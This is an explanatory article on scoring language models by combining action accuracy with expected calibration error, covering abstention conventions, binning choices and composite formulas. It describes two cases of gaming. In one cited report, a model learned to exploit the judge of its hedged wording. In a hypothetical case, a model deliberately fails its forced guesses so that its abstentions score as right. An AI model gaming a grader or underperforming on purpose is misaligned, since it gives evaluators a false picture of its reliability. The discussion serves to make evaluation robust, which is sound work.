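# Scoring language-model confidence by combining action accuracy with expected calibration error

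## What the score measures and the records it needs

A calibration-weighted score is a single number that measures how well a language model chooses what to do with a request and how well it estimates the probability that its choice is right. The model usually chooses between two actions, answering and abstaining (declining or replying "I don't know"), though some tests also let it ask a question back or hand the case to a person. The probability it estimates is its confidence, a number between 0 and 1. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model's actions are right, so about 80 percent of the actions given a confidence of 0.8 turn out right.

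In its usual form the score is

S = A × (1 − E)

Here A is action accuracy, the share of all test items on which the model took the right action. E is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of items with similar confidence. A model with an A of 0.80 and an E of 0.10 scores 0.72.

The case for combining the two measures starts with the problem that accuracy alone always rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. If a correct answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 5 percent chance of success is worth 0.05 points on average, while an admission of ignorance is worth zero. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, cites this incentive as part of the reason language models make things up. Accuracy figures also leave out how often a model declined to answer.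 *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a model with 0.85 accuracy that abstains on 5 percent of items behaves quite differently from one with 0.85 accuracy that abstains on 40 percent, and that current leaderboards cannot distinguish them. Action accuracy fixes some of this by counting abstention as correct on requests that call for it. But it does not account for how sure the model was, so ten wrong answers at a confidence of 0.99 lower the score exactly as much as ten at 0.51.

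Calibration alone is no better, because a forecaster who always reports the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no hint which predictions to trust. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in its definition of calibration. A model that is right on one item in ten and always reports a confidence of 0.10 has an E of zero. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a similar case, a comparison training run that rewarded a model for calibration over its whole output but not for being correct. Accuracy fell to nearly zero, and the model settled on empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. The product is close to zero for such a model because A is close to zero.

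The evidence suggests that accuracy cannot stand in for calibration. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini to report its confidence better. On new questions from the training domains, its ECE fell by 0.57 on average, while its accuracy changed by 0.01, which was within the noise. On one set of school mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04, which would nearly quadruple S if accuracy stayed the same. *MetaLoop*, by Petrova, Burden and Wynne, tested 12 models and 460 people on seven tasks. Accuracy also did not predict how well a model monitored its own uncertainty there, and highly accurate models routinely approved their own errors.

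No single paper established the product A × (1 − E), and it makes more sense to treat it as one of a family of similar scores. Another is the Composite Reliability Score in *Beyond Hallucinations* (2025), which divides a model's ECE by the largest ECE among the baseline models, subtracts the result from 1, and combines this with measures of robustness and uncertainty quantification. The worst-calibrated baseline therefore gets zero for calibration however small its error is, and adding a still worse model to the comparison raises the calibration scores of all the others. The plain 1 − E doesn't depend on which other models are in the comparison.

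### Four entries for every item

To compute A and E, an evaluator records each test item's right action, the action the model took, whether that action was right, and the model's confidence.

The right action is easy to determine when nobody could answer a request because it omits a necessary detail or rests on a false premise. It is harder to determine when an answer exists but the model doesn't know it. Models differ in what lies outside their capability, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* notes, so a single answer key may not fit them all. One option is to derive the key from performance. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which studies models that either implement a decision or pass it to someone else, counts escalation as correct when predictive accuracy under the item's conditions is below 75 percent, and implementation as correct above that. Under a rule like this, the same item can have different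 right actions for a strong and a weak predictor, which is sensible for deployment but makes it awkward to rank models against each other.

Some items also have more than one acceptable action. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) gives each case a set of acceptable actions. When the same model actions were scored against this set instead of a single reference action, accuracy was 0 to 8.8 percentage points higher.

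Recording what the model did requires deciding what counts as abstention. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a test of memory in models that handle images and text, counts three behaviours as abstention: choosing the explicit abstain option, giving no answer in the required format, and reaching the limit of 8,192 tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time) without an answer. This is a reasonable description of behaviour, since the user gets no answer in any of the three cases. But a score that credits abstention would then reward a malformed reply whenever the model should have declined the request. A reply cut off at the limit may also contain no confidence, so the evaluator has to decide how to handle the missing value when calculating E.

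The third entry needs a grader, because an answer counts as a right action only if its content is correct. For long or free-form answers, the grader is often another model. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether agents had succeeded, and found that it agreed with human experts on 90 to 95 percent of a checked subset. Labeling errors at that rate directly affect both A and E.

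### A test of 100 requests

Take a test of 100 requests, of which a model should answer 70 and decline 30. The example model produces these counts:

| Right action | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 52 | 10 | 8 | 70 |
| Decline | 0 | 12 | 18 | 30 |

Its right actions are the 52 correct answers and the 18 proper refusals, so A = 70/100 = 0.70. All 12 answers to requests in the second row count as wrong, even if one happens to be true.

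The 0.70 combines answering and abstaining, which *Abstain-R1* (2026), a training method for abstention, measures separately. By its measures, the model answers 52 of the 70 answerable requests correctly (74 percent) and wrongly declines 8 of them (11 percent). It is right on 84 percent of the 62 answerable requests it attempts. It declines only 60 percent of the requests it should decline. The model is therefore decent at answering but mediocre at abstaining, which is typical. *AgentAbstain* (2026) compared 17 models as agents, or systems that carry out tasks, and all except Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate at acting than at holding back.

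The score counts the eight abstentions in the first row as errors because the requests had answers. If the model would have got all eight wrong, a user may well have preferred that it abstain, but A treats a needless abstention and a false answer the same.

### Where the confidence comes from

The most direct way to get a model's confidence is to prompt it for a number along with its reply or just after it. This takes a single run and works on any model, including those that users can reach only through a company's interface. But before Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned them, both of their models overstated their confidence and kept to a narrow range of values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. Confidence can also be inferred from wording, by treating "it is probably" as less sure than "it is", but a model may learn to game this measure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training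 reward that distinguished confident from hedged answers in this way and was dropped after the model learned to exploit the judge that assessed the wording.

A second method reads confidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens. For a multiple-choice question, this can be the probability of the letter chosen. For longer answers, the evaluator can ask the model afterwards whether its answer is true or false and take the probability of "true". Both approaches need access to the probabilities, which many providers do not give. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of prompts that encourage abstention, could apply its token-probability baseline to only one of three models, the one that ran on local hardware. Token probabilities also attach to particular words rather than to meanings, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" can have different probabilities even though they mean the same thing. The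 mismatch is worse for abstentions, because a model can produce "I don't know" with near certainty whether or not it was right to decline.

The third method is to run the same request many times and measure how often the answers agree. It needs no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the computation and requires a way to judge which differently worded answers mean the same thing. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared this method with a stated probability, the true-or-false question and a further token-based method. They tested all four on the same 685,000 stored responses to science and mathematics questions, ten per prompt, from up to 20 models. Only agreement among answers was well calibrated. In models tuned to follow instructions, stated confidence showed no correlation with accuracy. This is strong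 evidence for using agreement on questions with a checkable answer, but weaker evidence for using it on actions, since a model can decline the same request ten times out of ten and be wrong each time.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that stated and token-based confidence do not measure the same thing. Values of S computed from different sources are therefore hard to compare. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Zhang and colleagues found an ECE of 0.454 for their agents' stated confidence and 0.424 for the token probabilities of the final step. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that softens overconfident probabilities, reduced the second figure to 0.139. This raises the factor 1 − E from 0.58 to 0.86, and S by about half, although the agents' answers stay the same. Evaluators should therefore report the source of the confidence and any correction along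 with S.

### Which event the confidence refers to

The score needs the model's probability that its action is right. Most of the literature on language models instead uses the probability that the model's answer is correct. The two are the same when the model answers a request it should answer, but only the first applies when it abstains, because there is no answer to judge.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses separate symbols for the belief that an answer is correct and the decision to give it. The same belief can justify answering or abstaining. At 60 percent confidence, answering is reasonable if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, but a mistake if the penalty is four times the reward.

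Confusing the two events can lower the score substantially. Suppose that the example model is perfectly calibrated on its 74 answers, none of which has a confidence near 0.10, and that it reports 0.10 on each of its 26 abstentions, meaning that an answer would have had a 10 percent chance of being correct. Of the 26 abstentions, 18 (69 percent) were right. An evaluator who mistakes the 0.10 for confidence in the action finds a gap of 0.59 between confidence and accuracy on about a quarter of the test. This raises E to 0.15 and lowers S from 0.70 to 0.59, a loss of about a sixth.

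The evaluator also can't fix this by flipping the number to 0.90. A model may have good reason to doubt its answer to a hard question that does have an answer, and abstaining on such a question is wrong under the example's key. Confidence in an abstention has to be the model's estimate of the probability that the request should be declined, and the safe way to get that estimate is to ask for it in those words.

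Published tests handle abstentions in several ways, few of which fit the score. *I-CALM* reports ECE once over answered items only and once over all items, with confidences from a second stage for the cases where the model first abstained. Both versions concern the correctness of an answer. Using the answered-only version in S would combine an A from 100 requests with an E from 74, so E would not test the model's judgement about when to abstain. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a study of small models that answer from retrieved documents, sets confidence to zero on abstentions triggered by a conflict. It reports that this worsened two of its five policies on a measure of how well confidence ranks answers. In the 100-request example, setting confidence to zero on every abstention would add 0.18 to E, one hundredth for each proper refusal. *Auditing Escalation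 Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* is closest to what S requires, since it compares stated confidence with whether the decision itself was correct. Its five models had average stated confidences between 0.83 and 0.95, with hardly any difference between right and wrong decisions, and their ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.54.

When an agent works through many steps, the evaluator must also choose whether to score the success of each step or of the whole task. Zhang and colleagues score the whole task. Lin and colleagues use a coin example to show why multiplying the confidences for the steps does not reliably give the right confidence for the task. Suppose an agent takes two steps that each succeed half the time, and it reports a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.5 for each. The product is 0.25. If both steps succeed when the same coin flip lands heads, however, the task succeeds half the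 time, and if one step needs heads and the other tails, the task never succeeds. An evaluator who scores whole tasks therefore needs a separate record of the agent's confidence in completing the whole task.

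## How expected calibration error is computed

The exact definition of expected calibration error covers all the items the model might ever face, and not only those in a test:

E = 𝔼 |P(right | c) − c|

Here c is the confidence, and P(right | c) is the probability that the action is right given that confidence. 𝔼 is the average over the confidences the model reports, weighted by how often each occurs. If a model reports 0.9 on half the items and is right on 80 percent of them, and reports 0.6 on the other half and is right on 60 percent of those, its E is 0.05.

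No finite test gives P(right | c) exactly, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out. Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so a test may contain a single item at 0.8137, and that item is simply right or wrong. Evaluators therefore group items with similar confidence into bins and compute

E = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

where n_b is the number of items in bin b, N is the number of items in the test, acc_b is the share of the bin's items that are right and conf_b is their mean confidence. Most papers use the name ECE for both formulas. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, prefers "estimated calibration error" for the binned sum, because it comes from a sample.

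### A worked example

Suppose that the model in the 100-request example, which took the right action 70 times, reported only four different confidences:

| Confidence | Items | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of items × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
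| Total | 100 | 70 | | | 0.070 |

The evaluator first sorts the items by confidence into bins, for example ten of width 0.1, six of which stay empty. For each occupied bin, the evaluator then takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy. Multiplying each gap by the bin's share of the items and adding the results gives the expected calibration error, E = 0.07. The gap of 0.15 in the lowest occupied bin is the widest, but it adds no more to E than the gap of 0.05 at 0.75 confidence, because the lowest bin holds only ten items.

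E ranges from 0 to 1. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model whose E is 1 because it answers everything correctly but reports a confidence of 0 each time.

### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the same numbers. Confidence is on the horizontal axis and accuracy is on the vertical axis, and each bin has a bar as high as its accuracy. The diagonal marks perfect calibration. In the example, the bars at 0.95 and 0.75 end 0.10 and 0.05 below the diagonal, the bar at 0.55 reaches it, and the bar at 0.25 rises 0.15 above it. A bar below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, and a bar above it indicates underconfidence. E doesn't distinguish between the two because it uses the absolute value of each gap.

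The bars don't show how many items each bin holds, so Guo and colleagues print a histogram of the confidences with each diagram. Scale AI adds error bars to its calibration curve for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions that it helped develop. Each error bar extends 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) above and below the bin's accuracy p, where n is the number of items in the bin. In the example's lowest bin, where four out of ten answers are right, the error bar would run from 0.10 to 0.70, so the result is compatible with a true rate of 0.25.

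Forecasters used these diagrams for predictions such as the chance of rain long before anyone applied them to neural networks. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) credits them to Murphy and Winkler in 1977. Naeini and colleagues proposed ECE as a single-number summary in 2015, but *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) calls their description ambiguous about how to form the bins and how to handle more than two classes.

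In 2017, Guo and colleagues computed expected calibration error with bins of equal width, using only the probability of the class that the network chose. They found that a 110-layer image classifier was much more confident than it was accurate, while an older five-layer design was well calibrated. Their version is easy to apply to language models because it needs only a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each item.

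### What happens when bins merge

If the evaluator puts all 100 items into one bin, the mean confidence is 0.74 and the accuracy is 0.70, so E falls from 0.07 to 0.04 even though the model has not changed. E falls because the model's underconfidence at 0.25 now cancels part of its overconfidence at 0.75 and 0.95.

Merging can never raise E. To see why, let D_b be the number of right actions in bin b minus the sum of the confidences in that bin. This equals n_b × (acc_b − conf_b), so the bin adds |D_b| / N to E. In the example the four values of D are −4, −1.5, 0 and 1.5. Their absolute values add up to 7, and 7/100 is the E of 0.07. Merging bins 1 and 2 replaces |D_1| + |D_2| with |D_1 + D_2|, and by the triangle inequality

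|D_1 + D_2| ≤ |D_1| + |D_2|

The two sides are equal when the two bins' gaps have the same sign or when one gap is zero. Merging the top two bins of the example therefore leaves E at 0.07. Merging the lower three lowers it to 0.04, because −1.5 and 1.5 cancel.

The rule holds only if every coarse bin is a union of finer ones. Going from ten equal-width bins to five merges neighbouring pairs, so E cannot rise. Going from 15 bins to ten moves the edges, so E can rise or fall. For example, confidences of 0.69 and 0.72 share a bin when there are 15 bins but not when there are ten.

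The same cancellation occurs when an evaluator pools several test sets. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several centres, computes calibration separately for each held-out set and then averages the results, so that overestimates in one set cannot offset underestimates in another. For a language-model benchmark with several tasks, the evaluator can likewise pool the tasks or average their separate E values. With fixed bins, the pooled E is never higher than the average weighted by each task's number of items, and it can be much lower.

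Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, similarly prove for the population definition that replacing each confidence with the average confidence in its bin never increases the calibration error. They also show that, for any set of bins, there is a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In such a case, the model is overconfident in about half of each bin and underconfident in the rest, so the errors cancel when averaged over the bin.

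Kumar and colleagues also found this effect in a real image classifier after standard recalibration. With 15 bins, its error appeared to be about 0.02, but measuring with finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. These figures are for the root-mean-square version of the error, but the researchers report the same pattern for ECE. Their final test set had 25,000 images. On a test of a few hundred items, extra bins also pick up gaps between confidence and accuracy that arise by chance, so using more bins doesn't necessarily bring E closer to the truth.

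Their objection applies to models that can output any number between 0 and 1. Language models often state only a few round confidence values, and the evaluator can then give each value its own bin, as in the worked example. This avoids averaging over different confidences and works well as long as each value has enough items.

### Choices that affect the result

*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) describes binned ECE as highly dependent on the binning scheme, so a published ECE value should come with a description of its bins. The most common bin counts are 10 and 15. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, while Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, use 10 bins with equal numbers of items.

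**Equal width or equal count.** Equal-width bins split the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. Neural networks tend to be very confident, so most items have confidence near 1, and Nixon and colleagues note that one or two bins then typically account for most of the ECE. Equal-count bins, also called adaptive bins, have edges set so that each bin holds the same number of items. Nixon and colleagues recommend equal-count bins because they made the rankings of recalibration methods much more stable across 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins.

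But equal-count bins are awkward when many items share the same confidence, which is common with stated confidences. Suppose the evaluator divides the example's 100 items into two bins of 50. The upper bin takes the 40 items at 0.95 and ten of the 30 at 0.75, but the definition doesn't determine which ten. If seven of the ten are right, the same rate as in the whole group, E is 0.05. If only one is right, E is 0.17. This can happen when a results file lists right actions before wrong ones and a program sorts it by confidence, leaving ties in their original order. The merging rule doesn't prevent this, because the cut splits items that have identical confidence. Keeping ties together solves the problem, but the bins are then no longer quite equal in size.

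In Guo and colleagues' scheme, each bin includes its upper edge but not its lower one, so with ten bins a confidence of 0.90 falls in the same bin as 0.85. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* uses the opposite rule, which puts 0.90 with 0.95. The choice matters when many confidences are round numbers that fall on bin edges. For example, suppose 50 items have a confidence of 0.90 and 40 of them are right, while another 50 have a confidence of 0.95 and all are right. Under the first rule, the two groups fall in separate bins with gaps of 0.10 and 0.05, and the expected calibration error is 0.075. Under the second, they share a bin with a mean confidence of 0.925 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the error is 0.025.

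The first rule also leaves a confidence of exactly 0 outside every bin. An image classifier never gives its chosen class a probability of 0, but a language model can state a confidence of 0, so code copied from image classification may drop such items without warning. The second rule would exclude a confidence of 1 in the same way, but the 2022 paper avoids this by extending the last bin slightly past 1.

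An empty bin has no accuracy or mean confidence, but its weight is zero, so the program can skip it. Empty bins still make the stated number of bins misleading. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that half the bins stay empty when confidence cannot fall below 0.5, so an evaluator who reports ten bins is using only five.

Missing confidences are a bigger concern for a combined score. The code in *AssertBench* (2025), a benchmark of self-assertion in language models, removes items without a confidence before computing the calibration error. If an evaluator computed S this way, E would cover fewer items than A, and a model could avoid part of the calibration test by omitting its confidence. Evaluators should report the number of removed items next to E.

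**Mean or midpoint.** The formula compares accuracy with the mean confidence in each bin, but some diagrams use the bin's midpoint instead. *MedML*, a model that predicts hospital admissions of children with COVID-19, uses midpoints to interpret its plot and means to compute ECE. With ten bins, the choice makes no difference in the worked example because all four confidences are midpoints. With five bins, the midpoints are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which give an E of 0.04, while the means still give 0.07. Means are the better choice because the model may never have reported a confidence equal to the midpoint.

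### Maximum, adaptive and root-mean-square error

Several related measures combine the same gaps differently. One is maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 in the example. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. But it ignores bin size, so here it depends entirely on ten items, and a bin whose only item is a confident mistake could push it close to 1.

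Nixon and colleagues define adaptive calibration error for classifiers that give a probability to every possible class. For each of K classes, they sort the probabilities into R groups of equal size, and then they average the gaps over all groups and classes:

ACE = (1 / KR) × Σ_k Σ_r |acc(r, k) − conf(r, k)|

When a language model reports one confidence per item, there is only one list of confidences to sort, so K is 1 and the measure is the same as ECE with equal-count bins. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls this version adaptive expected calibration error and uses a separate name for the version that covers every class.

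Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and takes the square root at the end:

RMS error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (acc_b − conf_b)² )

Squaring gives wide gaps more influence. In the example, the RMS error is √0.007, or about 0.084, while the ECE is 0.07. On the same bins, ECE is never larger than the RMS error. It is also never smaller than the square of the RMS error, because every gap is between 0 and 1 and squaring such a number cannot increase it. A published RMS error therefore gives a range for ECE, even without the underlying data.

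This is useful for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which reports calibration as RMS error. Phan, Gatti and colleagues asked models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 percent. The eight models in their main results had accuracies between 2.7 and 13.4 percent and RMS errors between 73 and 89 percent. GPT-4o had the highest error, at 89 percent, which puts its ECE between 0.79 and 0.89 on the same bins. The factor 1 − E could then be between 0.11 and 0.21, so using RMS error in place of ECE could cut a combined score by almost half.

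*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* does report ECE on the same exam, with values from 0.474 to 0.846 for ten models. Ranking these models against Phan and colleagues' on calibration would be a mistake, because both the statistics and the prompts differ.

Sources also conflict on what kind of bins the exam uses. Phan and colleagues took their code from *PixMix* (2021), a paper on image classifiers that uses adaptive bins. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of automated proofs in theoretical computer science, follows the exam's method and runs the released code on 398 items with a parameter, β, set to 40. In *AssertBench*, which uses the same formula, β is the number of items per bin. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the exam but describes 20 bins of equal width. The exam seems more likely to use equal-count bins, because its code came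 from *PixMix*.

If each bin holds a fixed number of predictions, the number of bins depends on the size of the test. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, puts 100 predictions in each bin. That gives 25 bins for a test of 2,500 questions but only two for a subset of 200, so overconfidence and underconfidence are more likely to cancel out in the subset. An evaluator who wants to compare a subset with the full test should use the same bin edges for both.

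## How accuracy and calibration error are combined

To use the formula A × (1 − E), the evaluator must decide when an abstention counts as right and which items E covers. These choices can matter more than the formula. In one of the experiments below, changing only the definition of a right abstention raises A from 0.36 to 0.71.

### When an abstention is right

Under the label convention, every test item has a label, usually from a human annotator, that indicates whether the model should answer it. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of abstention research, uses such labels to sort outcomes into the same five groups as the 100-request example. Abstaining on an item labelled answerable always counts as wrong, even if the model could only have guessed the answer.

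Under the forced-answer convention, abstaining is correct if the model would have answered incorrectly. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) chose this definition in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* because users interact with a model's answers rather than its parameters or training data.

The two conventions differ mainly in how they treat abstentions. In the example, the model abstained on eight requests it should have answered. Suppose its answers to six of them would have been wrong, and the 18 requests it properly declined had no right answer. The label convention then gives an A of 0.70, and the forced-answer convention gives 0.76.

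The difference is much larger on a test where every question has an answer, such as PopQA, the set of factual questions used in *I-CALM*. The published rates for GPT-5 mini imply that it answered about 36 percent of the questions correctly and abstained on another 35 percent that it would have got wrong. A is therefore 0.36 if all abstentions count as errors and 0.71 if abstentions on questions it would have got wrong count as correct.

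Published metrics sometimes mix the conventions. Wen and colleagues credit their formula for abstention accuracy to Feng and colleagues but apply it to human labels, so "abstention accuracy" can mean two different quantities. Abstention recall is the share of cases needing abstention in which the model abstained. Wen and colleagues' formula for it combines both conventions by dividing proper refusals by the sum of proper refusals and all wrong answers, including wrong answers to requests labelled answerable. In the example, this gives 18/40, or 0.45, although the model declined 18 of the 30 requests labelled for refusal, or 0.60.

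The forced-answer convention also requires an answer to every question, including those on which the model abstains. Feng and colleagues collect the answers first, then use a separate method to decide whether to keep each one. In *I-CALM*, the model first chooses whether to abstain, and must still give its best guess in the same reply if it does.

This second order lets a model manipulate its score, because a wrong guess makes the abstention count as right. If the example model deliberately failed its forced answers, all eight needless abstentions would count as right and A would rise to 0.78. A model that abstained on everything and failed every guess would reach an A of 1. The same bias could arise unintentionally if a model puts less effort into a guess after saying it doesn't know.

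An evaluator can check whether a model's forced guesses are sincere by comparing its total accuracy, including those guesses, with its accuracy when simply asked to answer. For GPT-5 mini, the rates in *I-CALM* work out to about 45 percent and 46 percent, so its guesses seem to have been sincere. But the prompt offered no points for guessing wrong, and nobody trained the model on the resulting score, so this is weak evidence about a model that developers have optimised for the test.

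For a public ranking, the label convention is safer because the model can't influence the key, even though it penalises some useful abstentions.

### Which items the calibration error covers

The worked example with an E of 0.07 covers every item and uses the model's confidence in its action. But many evaluators have only the model's confidence in its answers, so they must decide how to handle abstentions.

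Leaving out abstentions makes E depend on which questions the model chose to answer. For GPT-5 mini on PopQA, *I-CALM* reports an ECE of 0.147 over answered items and 0.104 over all items, using forced guesses where the model abstained. For Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, including all items raises ECE from 0.308 to 0.332. On SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of factual questions, Llama-3-8B has an ECE of 0.875 over answered items and 0.594 over all items. The factor 1 − E is therefore either 0.125 or 0.406, so the choice of items could more than triple S.

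Neither version of ECE includes a confidence in the abstention, because *I-CALM* prompts the model to leave the confidence blank when it says "I don't know" and then to state a confidence in its best guess. An evaluator can derive the missing number from the guess under the forced-answer convention, though not under the label convention, because a forced-answer abstention is right exactly when the guess is wrong. For example, a confidence of 0.3 in the guess means a confidence of 0.7 in the abstention.

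This conversion can hide calibration errors if the evaluator puts answers and abstentions in the same bins. Suppose a model gives 20 answers at a confidence of 0.7, of which 12 are right, and abstains on 20 other items, where its guesses have a confidence of 0.3 and four of them are right. The model's confidence in its answers and guesses is 0.1 too high in both groups, so E is 0.10. After the conversion, all 40 actions have a confidence of 0.7. The 12 right answers and 16 right abstentions make 28 right actions out of 40, or 70 percent, so E falls to zero. Binning answers and abstentions separately keeps E at 0.10.

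Feng and colleagues instead compute an ECE for the decision to abstain. Each of their methods produces an abstain likelihood for every question. This likelihood is 1 − p for methods that start from a confidence p in the answer, and the probability of the "false" option for methods that prompt the model to judge its answer true or false. They then use the ECE formula to compare these likelihoods with what they call abstain accuracy.

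The likelihood of abstaining is most naturally compared with the share of answers that were wrong. If that likelihood is 1 − p, this is ordinary ECE on forced answers, since |(1 − p) − (1 − acc)| equals |p − acc|. But the paper also uses "abstain accuracy" for the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to answer. Under that reading, a model that gives a 5 percent likelihood of abstaining and then answers correctly would have a gap of 0.95. Anyone who reuses the measure should specify which comparison they made.

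In their results for Mistral-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a combined score would separate two methods with almost identical abstention accuracy. One method abstains when the model's stated confidence is low, and its accuracy is 0.639. The other, called Compete, abstains when opposing arguments written by other models usually change the answer, and its accuracy is 0.640. Their abstain ECEs are 0.175 and 0.448. With these figures in place of E, the product is 0.53 for stated confidence and 0.35 for Compete. A method that asks other models to review the answer has the highest accuracy, 0.712, but its ECE of 0.356 reduces its product to 0.46.

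Feng and colleagues describe Compete as one of the best-calibrated methods. Their own figures for this test put it second to last of eight.

### Product, mean, difference and harmonic mean

An evaluator can combine A and E in several ways. The table applies four rules to three models. The first is the example model, with an A of 0.70 and an E of 0.07. The second is right on 10 percent of items and perfectly calibrated. The third is right on 55 percent but always reports a confidence of 1, so its E is 0.45.

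| Rule | Formula | Example model | Rarely right, calibrated | More often right, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A × (1 − E) | 0.651 | 0.100 | 0.303 |
| Equal-weight mean | (A + 1 − E) / 2 | 0.815 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Difference | A − E | 0.630 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Harmonic mean | 2A(1 − E) / (A + 1 − E) | 0.799 | 0.182 | 0.550 |

The mean and the difference always rank models in the same order, because the mean is half the difference plus 0.5. The two weaker models tie under both rules, but the product and the harmonic mean rank the more accurate one higher.

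The score uses a product because either factor can then act as a veto. If either factor is zero, the score is zero, and if either is 0.10, the score can't exceed 0.10. In a mean, a high value on one measure compensates for a low value on the other, so a model that is always wrong but reports zero confidence still gets 0.5. Subtracting calibration error from accuracy gives that model zero, but this has no veto either, since it deducts the same amount for a calibration error of 0.10 whether accuracy is 0.20 or 0.90. The harmonic mean also has a veto, but a weaker one, since the score can reach 0.182 when one factor is 0.10.

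**The exchange rate.** Each rule implies a price at which a developer can trade calibration for accuracy. For the product, small changes in A and E change the score by

dS = (1 − E) dA − A dE

Setting dS to zero gives the trades that leave the score unchanged:

dE/dA = (1 − E) / A

For the example model, the product's rate is 0.93/0.70, or about 1.33, so one extra point of accuracy offsets about 1.33 extra points of ECE. The rate is higher for weak models, reaching 3 when A is 0.20 and E is 0.40, so the product gives developers the most reason to work on accuracy when the model is often wrong. The harmonic mean's rate is the square of the product's, or about 1.77 for the example model. For the difference and the equal-weight mean, the rate is always one to one.

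In practice, when the product S = A(1 − E) is close to zero, the cause is mostly low accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its E is its mean confidence minus A. Mean confidence can't exceed 1, so E can't exceed 1 − A, and S can't fall below A². A model with an A of 0.70 that reports full confidence every time therefore scores 0.49, a loss of 30 percent. At an A of 0.95, the loss from overconfidence is at most 5 percent, so the maximum penalty shrinks as models become more accurate. E can approach 1 only if a model reports low confidence when it is right and high confidence when it is wrong, or does one of these on nearly every item.

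A and E both depend on the same record of right and wrong actions, although the exchange rate treats them as separate quantities. Suppose the example model gets one more item right with its confidences unchanged. If the item is in the group at 0.95, where the model is overconfident, accuracy rises to 0.71, E falls to 0.06, and the product rises from 0.651 to 0.667. If the item is in the group at 0.25, where the model is underconfident, accuracy still rises to 0.71, but E rises to 0.08 and the product reaches only 0.653. In this second case, the difference A − E stays at 0.63, so the extra right action doesn't change the score under that rule.

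The product can even fall when a model becomes more accurate. A model that reports 0.70 confidence on each of 100 items and gets 90 right has an E of 0.20 and a product of 0.720. If it gets one more right, E rises to 0.21 and the product drops to 0.719. This can happen only if A and E add up to more than 1, which requires considerable underconfidence. Most of the language models in the studies above are overconfident, so the problem should be rare, but a developer could cause it by correcting overconfidence too strongly.

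### Published composites that include calibration error

The Composite Reliability Score in *Beyond Hallucinations* is a weighted mean of three parts, each with a weight of one third. The first is ECE, rescaled against the worst baseline model. The second is robustness, the share of its accuracy that a model keeps when typos, paraphrases or adversarial rewrites alter the questions. The third measures how well the model's uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy has no weight of its own, so a model that is right on 20 percent of questions both before and after the changes gets full marks for robustness.

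Across ten open models and five question-answering sets, the published scores range from 0.81 for Mistral-8x22B to 0.52 for Falcon-7B. The top three and bottom three models stayed in the same order under two other weightings, one with half the weight on calibration and the other with half on robustness.

The rescaling matters more than the weights here. The models' average ECEs lie between 0.031 and 0.062, so the plain factor 1 − E would range only from 0.938 to 0.969, and calibration would hardly affect the ranking. Dividing E by the worst ECE before subtracting it from 1 gives a factor of 0.50 for the best-calibrated model and zero for Falcon-7B.

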